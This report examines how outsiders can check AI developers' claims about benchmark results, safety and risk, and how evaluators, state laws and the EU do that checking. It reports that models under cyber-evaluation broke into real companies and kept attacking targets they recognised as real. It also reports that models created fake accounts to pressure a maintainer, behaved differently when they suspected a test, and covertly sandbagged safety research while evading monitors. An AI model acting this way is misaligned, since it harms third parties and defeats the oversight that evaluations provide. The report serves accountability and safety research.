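Developers can also choose which benchmark results to publish. In April 2026 CAISI examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. On the tests DeepSeek reported, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. On CAISI's tests it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

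CAISI combined its results using a method used in school examinations. It assumes that a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*θ* − *δ*))), so a model has an even chance when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results and put the models on a common scale. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999. A gap of 200 points means the stronger model has about three times the odds of solving a given task.

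Most of that gap came from particular kinds of work. The two models were almost level on GPQA Diamond, at 90 and 91 percent, and DeepSeek V4 scored slightly higher on all three mathematics tests. But on PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and kept private, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. DeepSeek V4 was also 14 points behind on a set of hacking challenges.

Training on test questions could explain why DeepSeek V4 did relatively better on public benchmarks than on PortBench, whose problems are hidden and so cannot have been memorized. However, it also did badly on the hacking challenges, which were public. DeepSeek may instead have built a model that was stronger in science and mathematics than in long practical tasks, then reported the tests that suited the model.

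CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. But the eight-month estimate depends on CAISI's judgment that hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics should count equally. A buyer who only needed help with science could reasonably weight them differently. CAISI is also a US agency comparing American products with Chinese ones, so its choice of subjects deserves some scrutiny.

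Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, were partly right. The company called it the strongest open model on standard programming tests and said its ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for programming. But GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, against 61 percent for Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker on that test than the older Opus 4.6. Overall, CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5.2, which was about six months old.

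Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2's hacking ability. CAISI found that the model was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 and probably better than any earlier open-weight model. For an official worried about cyberattacks, the missing result mattered more than any overstatement about programming, and discounting Z.ai's published scores by a percentage could not have corrected for it.

CAISI warns that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because it uses different prompts, scaffolds and computing budgets. Comparing a developer's score for its own model with CAISI's score for a competitor would therefore exaggerate the developer's lead. It is safer to compare models that CAISI has tested in the same way, such as Kimi K2 Thinking (56 percent) and GPT-5 (63 percent) in CAISI's late 2025 evaluation of Kimi.

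### When the test is faulty

Two evaluators can agree on a model's score and still be wrong about what it can do if the test is flawed. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and removed those that seemed unfair. Developers widely used the remaining 500 to show how well their models could program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) found that many of these were unfair too.

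OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the instructions, so a model could fix the fault correctly and still fail by choosing another name. Other tests checked for features that were not in the instructions.

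OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. For at least some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could repeat the original fix or exact details of the problem. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled a detail from the software's release notes that the hidden tests required but the instructions left out.

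Unfair tests make a capable model look worse, while memorized answers make it look better. The net effect may differ from one model to the next, so an official could not correct the scores by taking a standard percentage off each one.

The 59.4 percent figure applies only to problems that o3 did not reliably solve. It comes to about 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the full benchmark. The true number could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the rest, and some of those problems may have tests that accept incorrect fixes. OpenAI had created the benchmark and used it to promote its own models, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the flaws.

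OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. The top score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If only about 70 percent of the tasks were sound, at least 10 percentage points of that top score must have come from broken tasks.

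Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from a project's record of past changes instead of solving the problem, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The Decoder also reported that a misconfigured test environment caused an unusually high SWE-bench score for the model IQuest-Coder. CAIS's successful retest of GPT-5.4 was therefore good evidence that OpenAI had reported its SWE-Bench Pro score accurately, but much weaker evidence of how well the model could program.

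Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the FrontierMath problems, but that test had serious errors too. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Both of the disputed o3 scores came from earlier versions.

### Claims that are easier or harder to check

Some claims need almost no trust in the developer. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a five-page proof, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. For decades mathematicians had asked whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (roughly, every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space) maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. The proof gives a counterexample, so the answer is no.

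The mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* that a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers, which verify each logical step. Proof checkers apply the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so Anthropic's commercial interest does not affect the result. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, which they can do by reading it. The checkers cannot confirm Anthropic's separate claim that an internal model found the argument.

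In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists use to edit genes. A dispute over who deserved credit followed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

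Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. According to The New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. If accurate, this statement answers the suggestion that the idea came from the Copenhagen team's conversations, but it doesn't establish how much Anthropic's staff helped.

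Other biologists can look for the enzyme system in the same databases and study what it does, but that won't show who chose where to search or which results to pursue. Anthropic holds the complete record of the staff's instructions and the agents' work, which would be much better evidence of who made those choices.

A company's claims about its own rate of progress are even harder to check. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. DeepMind credited the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

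In an interview published on November 29, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International reported the remarks in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both accounts could be true. AI might have contributed a lot to progress that would otherwise have slowed, leaving the overall rate about the same. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing more recent work. But the first account would reassure a regulator worried about runaway progress, while the second might appeal more to investors. Outsiders can't choose between them without DeepMind's internal data and its method for calculating the index.

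Contracts can prevent even simple checks. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly bought an AI system under terms that banned any "test or review" of it. The vendor removed the ban after last-minute negotiations, which suggests the ban may have been standard wording that other customers accepted without noticing.

### Whether anyone keeps score

No public dataset appears to record developers' capability claims when they make them and score them against later evidence. Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond comparison comes closest, but it covers only eight models on one test at a single point in time. By contrast, McNicol's database of weapon programs spans more than four decades.

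The separate AI retests cannot provide a reliable base rate either. Reporters and evaluators pay most attention to surprising or important claims, so a simple count of the retests could make developers look much less accurate than they usually are. CAISI compared its own results with the companies' claims in its reviews of DeepSeek and Z.ai, but did not give the developer's scores in its review of Kimi K2 Thinking.

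More retests of public models would still leave out some of the most important claims. Epoch AI reports its own test results only for models it can run, which excludes systems that a company uses only in-house.

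## 2023 to 2026: AI safety claims and what happened afterwards

Outsiders can rerun a developer's programming test, but they usually find safety claims harder to check. For example, before releasing a model, a company might promise to test whether the model can hack into computers, later report that it ran the tests on a sealed network, and then judge that the model poses little risk.

An official can check the promise by finding out whether the company ran the tests. To check the report, the official needs evidence about the network, such as its settings and traffic logs. The judgment that risk is low is the hardest to check, because a dangerous model can go a long time without causing harm, and an accident can happen even when the judgment was sound.

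### Promises to the White House

Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased models from theft and reporting publicly on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies.

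The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the original wording. A company earned a point for an item if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the item described. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

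Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep a promise privately and still score zero. The average therefore doesn't show that companies broke almost half their promises. This matters most for the commitment to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Companies averaged 17 percent on it, and 11 scored zero. Some may have kept quiet about their defenses to avoid helping thieves, and others mostly didn't develop models. Apple had also signed only five months before the cutoff.

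The scores could also be too generous, because the researchers relied on the companies' own documents. A company that describes a good security policy may not follow it.

Vague wording made some promises hard to score. For example, companies agreed to "empower" their trust and safety teams but didn't specify what that would involve. The July 2023 commitments also covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company behind the leaders could sign without having to do anything for its next model. That September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's current best model.

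Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments and a public progress report, for example after six months. They also found that companies often removed old documents from their websites, so an official who wants to score a promise later should keep a dated copy of it.

### Tests that reached real companies

A company's report can also be wrong even when the company believes it. Evaluators often measure hacking ability with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model tries to break into a fictional organization's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They usually turn off the safeguards that would stop a released model from hacking, to find out what the underlying model can do. The exercise is therefore safe only if the model cannot reach real targets.

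On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during the evaluations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the test environment, built by the company Irregular, had a live connection that neither company had noticed.

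In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name. Over four runs, it broke into the company's systems, took passwords and other credentials, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model recognized that the company was real but continued.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a third organization's application, but stopped after concluding that the application was real.

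Anthropic found these incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one of its own on July 21. OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began searching its records two days after the disclosure and identified all three incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the intrusion.

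In another case, Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a security flaw at another company (*Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing*, CNN, carried by ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). Google's Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May, reportedly without taking any information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). Google was one of the last big AI companies to disclose a lapse (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026).

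| Developer | How the models reached the internet | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The models exploited an unknown software flaw | OpenAI disclosed it on July 21 |
| Anthropic | Irregular's test environment had an open connection | Anthropic disclosed it on July 30 |
| Anthropic | The UK AI Security Institute had allowed access for its own tests | The institute disclosed it on August 4 |
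| Meta | Irregular's test environment had an open connection | The Information reported it, and Meta confirmed it on August 5 |
| Google | Irregular had apparently misconfigured the test | The Wall Street Journal reported it, and Google confirmed it in September |

The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases all involved the same supplier, Irregular, so an official working out a base rate shouldn't count them as three independent failures. Irregular said Meta's incident had exactly the same cause as Anthropic's. But the developers could have checked their supplier's work. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have tested the internet connections beforehand and watched the exercises as they ran.

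The incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) shows that a government tester can misjudge containment too. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time. Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

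### How Anthropic's account changed

In July Anthropic had called its three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the model to act as its developers intend. Anthropic withdrew that view in September 2026 after a longer investigation:

| Anthropic's account in July | Anthropic's account in September |
|---|---|
| There were three incidents, the earliest in April. | There were four, the earliest in January. |
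| The models attacked real targets because they believed these were simulated. | The models were reckless, and their reasoning was biased toward continuing the task. |
| The newest model stopped when it realized its target was real. | It may have stopped by luck, because it usually kept attacking when researchers reran the exercise. |
| The safeguards on released models would have blocked the behavior. | The hacking filters on one released model would have blocked the three main incidents. |

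The July account relied heavily on the models' chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. Mythos 5 wrote early on that uploading the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

The investigators tested that explanation by rerunning the model from points in the original record and changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but attacked about as often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The investigators also showed individual results from the exercise to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognize a real system.

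Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. The company had warned that details in its first account might change, but all three corrections in the table made the story less favorable to Anthropic. An official reading a company's first explanation of an incident could reasonably expect later evidence to make the company look worse.

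The main facts of the three incidents held up better than Anthropic's interpretation of them, but the count was wrong. An automated search had missed some records involving internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate.

### Judging that risk is low

Anthropic had also published a broader risk assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. The report called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating for high-stakes settings from very low to low, but noted that the evidence could still support the lower rating.

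The 2025 judgment covered earlier models, and none of the break-ins was a catastrophe, so they don't prove it wrong. But almost any outcome short of a catastrophe would be compatible with a rating of "very low", so officials can learn little about the accuracy of such ratings by waiting to see what happens. A cost estimate is much easier to score because officials can eventually compare it with the final bill.

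The August risk report covered evidence up to July 15, eight days before Anthropic began the search that uncovered the break-ins. Some of the break-ins had already happened, but the company didn't know about them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind a finding and withdraw it automatically if a key assumption fails. Under that rule, any safety finding that depended on sealed test environments would have lapsed in July.

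METR staff reviewed part of the August report and agreed with the company's reasoning, but checking that reasoning could not have revealed the break-ins either. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

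Incident rates can also mislead. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. In the UK institute's tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in nine of 43 runs, or about 21 percent. The institute counted a wider range of actions and tested one unusually aggressive model with the internet deliberately switched on, while Anthropic's search covered many models and exercises. As with the Navy helicopter's missile-aiming system, the average is a poor guide to the worst conditions.

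### When a model suspects a test

Some AI models behave differently in tests, which UK AISI calls evaluation awareness. Such a model can do well in an evaluation and still be dangerous, like a driver who slows down only near speed cameras.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a prerelease version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of the cases UK AISI tested. Suppose a model takes a harmful shortcut in 10 percent of real tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs, evaluators will see the shortcut in only 0.4 percent of runs (0.04 × 10 percent), which is one twenty-fifth of the real rate.

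A model can also suspect that it is being tested and behave no differently, so the 96 percent figure does not show how far off the results are. Anthropic has tried to measure when suspicion affects behavior by reading signals inside the model and judging whether they connect to a particular choice. It found such a connection in 43 percent of its audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company provided little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

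A model can also behave worse because it believes a situation is artificial. Mythos 5 justified its attacks by reasoning that its targets were simulated. A developer might dismiss a bad test result because the model might have behaved well if it had thought the victims were real.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason not to dismiss such results. The researchers recreated the UK institute's exercise as a simulation and asked the model directly about its scope. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less strongly. The researchers advise evaluators to treat harmful behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

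This uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether newer models are safer. In Anthropic's re-creation of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suggested that changes in training had reduced the biased reasoning. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the result to real situations.

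Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A fall from 80 to 30 percent would be substantial progress if training caused it, but much weaker evidence of safety if the newer models had mainly become better at spotting tests.

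Even a genuine pass covers only the behavior that evaluators thought to test. UK AISI tested whether models acting as AI researchers would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview did so 7 percent of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. Yet Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe because they never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits.

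Monitoring models in use could make up for some of these gaps, but it has its own problems. A monitor is often another AI model that reads the first one's actions and reasoning. Anthropic found that one new set of monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A different set, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the UK institute had expected.

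### What candor is worth

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about the hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This fits Anthropic's incidents well, since nobody else appears to have noticed them, but it fits the others less well. Hugging Face's security team had spotted suspicious activity in the OpenAI case, and journalists broke the news about Meta and Google.

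Several companies published facts that outsiders would have struggled to find. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-6 Astra model had covertly done worse work on some safety research, and that its own monitors had mostly missed it.

If officials only count published failures, they will penalize the companies that search hardest for them. Suppose two companies each have ten serious incidents in a year. One searches thoroughly, finds eight and publishes them all, while the other barely looks, finds two and publishes one. The first company will appear eight times as dangerous as the second.

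The size of the search matters as much as the number of incidents. After finding its fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. Claude might have missed some, as the first search had. But finding nothing more in a search that large is much better evidence than silence from a company that has not described any search. If a company has published nothing and no law requires it to report, officials should treat its number of incidents as unknown instead of zero.

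Candor should also increase officials' trust in some claims more than others. A company usually has little to gain by inventing a break-in that embarrasses it, so an official can accept the basic facts with only a small discount. The company's explanation deserves more caution. Anthropic was candid about the break-ins in July but still gave too favorable an account of why they happened.

Publishing the underlying evidence further reduces the need for trust. Anthropic released the record of the PyPI attack so that others could check its analysis. It kept the other records private to protect the victims, though it agreed to give METR access. Meta's spokesperson attributed the company's incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a short statement. That explanation may well be right, but outsiders had much less to check.

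A company might also disclose a failure because it expects the news to come out anyway. The victim in OpenAI's case had already noticed something wrong, but the victims in Anthropic's case had not. Anthropic's decision to search and publish is therefore stronger evidence of candor, although one of the victims might have gone public after Anthropic notified them on July 27.

Developers' claims about the repairs they make after an incident need checking like any others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made in the month after the disclosure, including closer monitoring, more secure test environments and new requirements for outside testing companies. Anthropic's earlier honesty is a reason to believe it made these changes. But it had sincerely believed its test environments were sealed, so an official would still want someone to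 test the connections.

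## 2025 to 2026: laws and outside assessors for AI

Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the safety of the most powerful AI models, and in August 2026 the European Union gained the power to inspect such models. That autumn Anthropic gave staff from METR access to its offices and agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture for further evaluations, while OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations. Government institutes in the United States and Britain were already testing models. These checks work on very different terms:

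| Check | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker can see | Whether it can publish | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | No outside checker required | No audit to pay for | State officials see company documents and incident reports | The company publishes its own documents | The state can seek fines |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The company | The company | Evidence of whether the company complies | The company publishes a summary and a redacted report | The state can seek fines |
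| European Commission | The Commission | The public | Documents, models and source code | Yes, within secrecy rules | Orders, limits on sales, fines |
| CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | The government | The public | Public models, plus whatever companies agree to share | Yes, within agreements with the developer | The company decides what to fix |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no fee | Much of what an employee can see | Yes, but Anthropic can require redactions | Publicity |
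| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Planned access like an employee's | No agreed standard yet | No set consequence |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | At least two take no fee | Selected models, records and staff | Yes, but OpenAI can seek redactions and delays | Publicity, and in one case a full report to a board committee |

By early December 2026, only the government tests and METR's reviews had produced findings that outsiders could compare with a developer's account. California's law had been in force for 11 months and had produced documents, but it was too early to tell how accurate they were. New York's and Illinois's laws were due to take effect in January 2027. OpenAI's assessors were just starting, and the European Commission was still preparing its first formal investigations of the hacking incidents.

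### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill that would have required yearly outside audits. An analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch".

The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They have to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe any part outsiders played. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

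The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the events it lists count only if someone dies or is hurt. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The AI models that broke into real companies in 2026 injured nobody, so the law may not have required anyone to report the break-ins.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its own framework, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Like the False Claims Act, the rule is therefore better suited to dealing with lies than with optimism. A company that invented a test result could face a penalty, while one that reasonably but wrongly judged a model safe would not.

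Insiders can sometimes supply the evidence needed to prove a lie, as a laboratory employee did at the Bradken foundry. California protects certain employees who report serious dangers. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process, update the employee monthly and give directors quarterly summaries, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

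New York's RAISE Act covers developers above the same $500 million revenue threshold. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York had opened registration for these companies by November 2026.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either of the other state laws. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety.

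According to a fact sheet from Carahsoft, a technology distributor, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, and must also send the results to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees this as a shift from asking companies to describe their safety work to asking them to demonstrate it. The firm compares the audits to those under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms.

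How much the audits show will depend on their scope. DLA Piper (2026) says they cover compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks. If auditors read their task that way, they will mostly check whether a company followed its own rules, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. But the auditor must also make recommendations, which might expose a weak framework even when the company has complied with it.

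Auditors will also have to decide what counts as adequate evidence. The law requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Financial auditors have detailed rules for checking a company's accounts, but there are no comparable rules for judging whether an AI developer searched hard enough for a dangerous ability. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different conclusions from the same records.

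### The EU's powers and planned investigations

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, when companies offer them in Europe. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

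Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents from a company. If the documents don't settle the question, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for the source code. It can also fine a company for supplying misleading information in response to a demand. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

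The Commission may soon use these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed hacking incidents that summer. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

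Some lawyers argue that the incidents fall outside the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. That argument would be weaker for any model the company was already offering in Europe at the time of the test. If the exemption applies, the EU's strongest powers would not cover some of the riskiest periods in a model's development.

### What government testers have changed

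CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute choose their own staff and have public funding, but they have depended on companies' cooperation to see models before release. In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

More recent federal commitments on outside checks have also been pledges. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

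Voluntary testing has led to some repairs. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI's testers combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks an AI agent, and could then take control of the agent's computer about half the time. They could also impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

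Anthropic reported the same month that the two institutes had found several ways around the filters that block dangerous requests. One was a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different harmful questions. This finding led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single weakness.

These two accounts are better evidence than a general statement that testing was useful, because each describes a fault and a change. But both come from the companies, which have more reason to publicize the flaws they fixed than any they left alone, so the accounts can't be used to estimate how often the institutes' warnings led to changes.

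The institutes also have less influence than the Pentagon's test office had, because that office could report directly to Congress. A developer that disliked a finding could release the model anyway, and the voluntary agreements did not oblige it to give the same access next time. CAISI needs no permission to test an open-weight model, so it could examine DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models without the companies' help. It can also test a closed model after release, as any customer could, but it needs the company's help to study it without its safety filters.

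### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but AI companies give it access and computing credits, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

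METR had already disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk from Anthropic's models automating research.

Anthropic's models had done so well on most of the relevant tests that the results now revealed little about their limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR explains. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all give the same answer, as many as 17 percent of their colleagues could disagree at the usual 95 percent confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17). METR criticized the survey's questions and cited its own earlier research on how poorly people judge such matters. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

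METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team's first report from inside the company, addressed that possibility. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR read. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered an overall figure above 2 plausible.

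METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the limit and how uncertain the company was. Only someone who had read the private version could have pointed this out.

Most of the METR staff who worked on the November assessment estimated a speed-up of about a factor of two for abilities on well-specified tasks. Readers must take much of the reasoning on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that it had accepted redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table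 of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The redactions matter more because METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion. The report still gives officials an opinion from someone other than the developer, but they cannot easily check that opinion.

A month before the team moved in, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR was too closely tied to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

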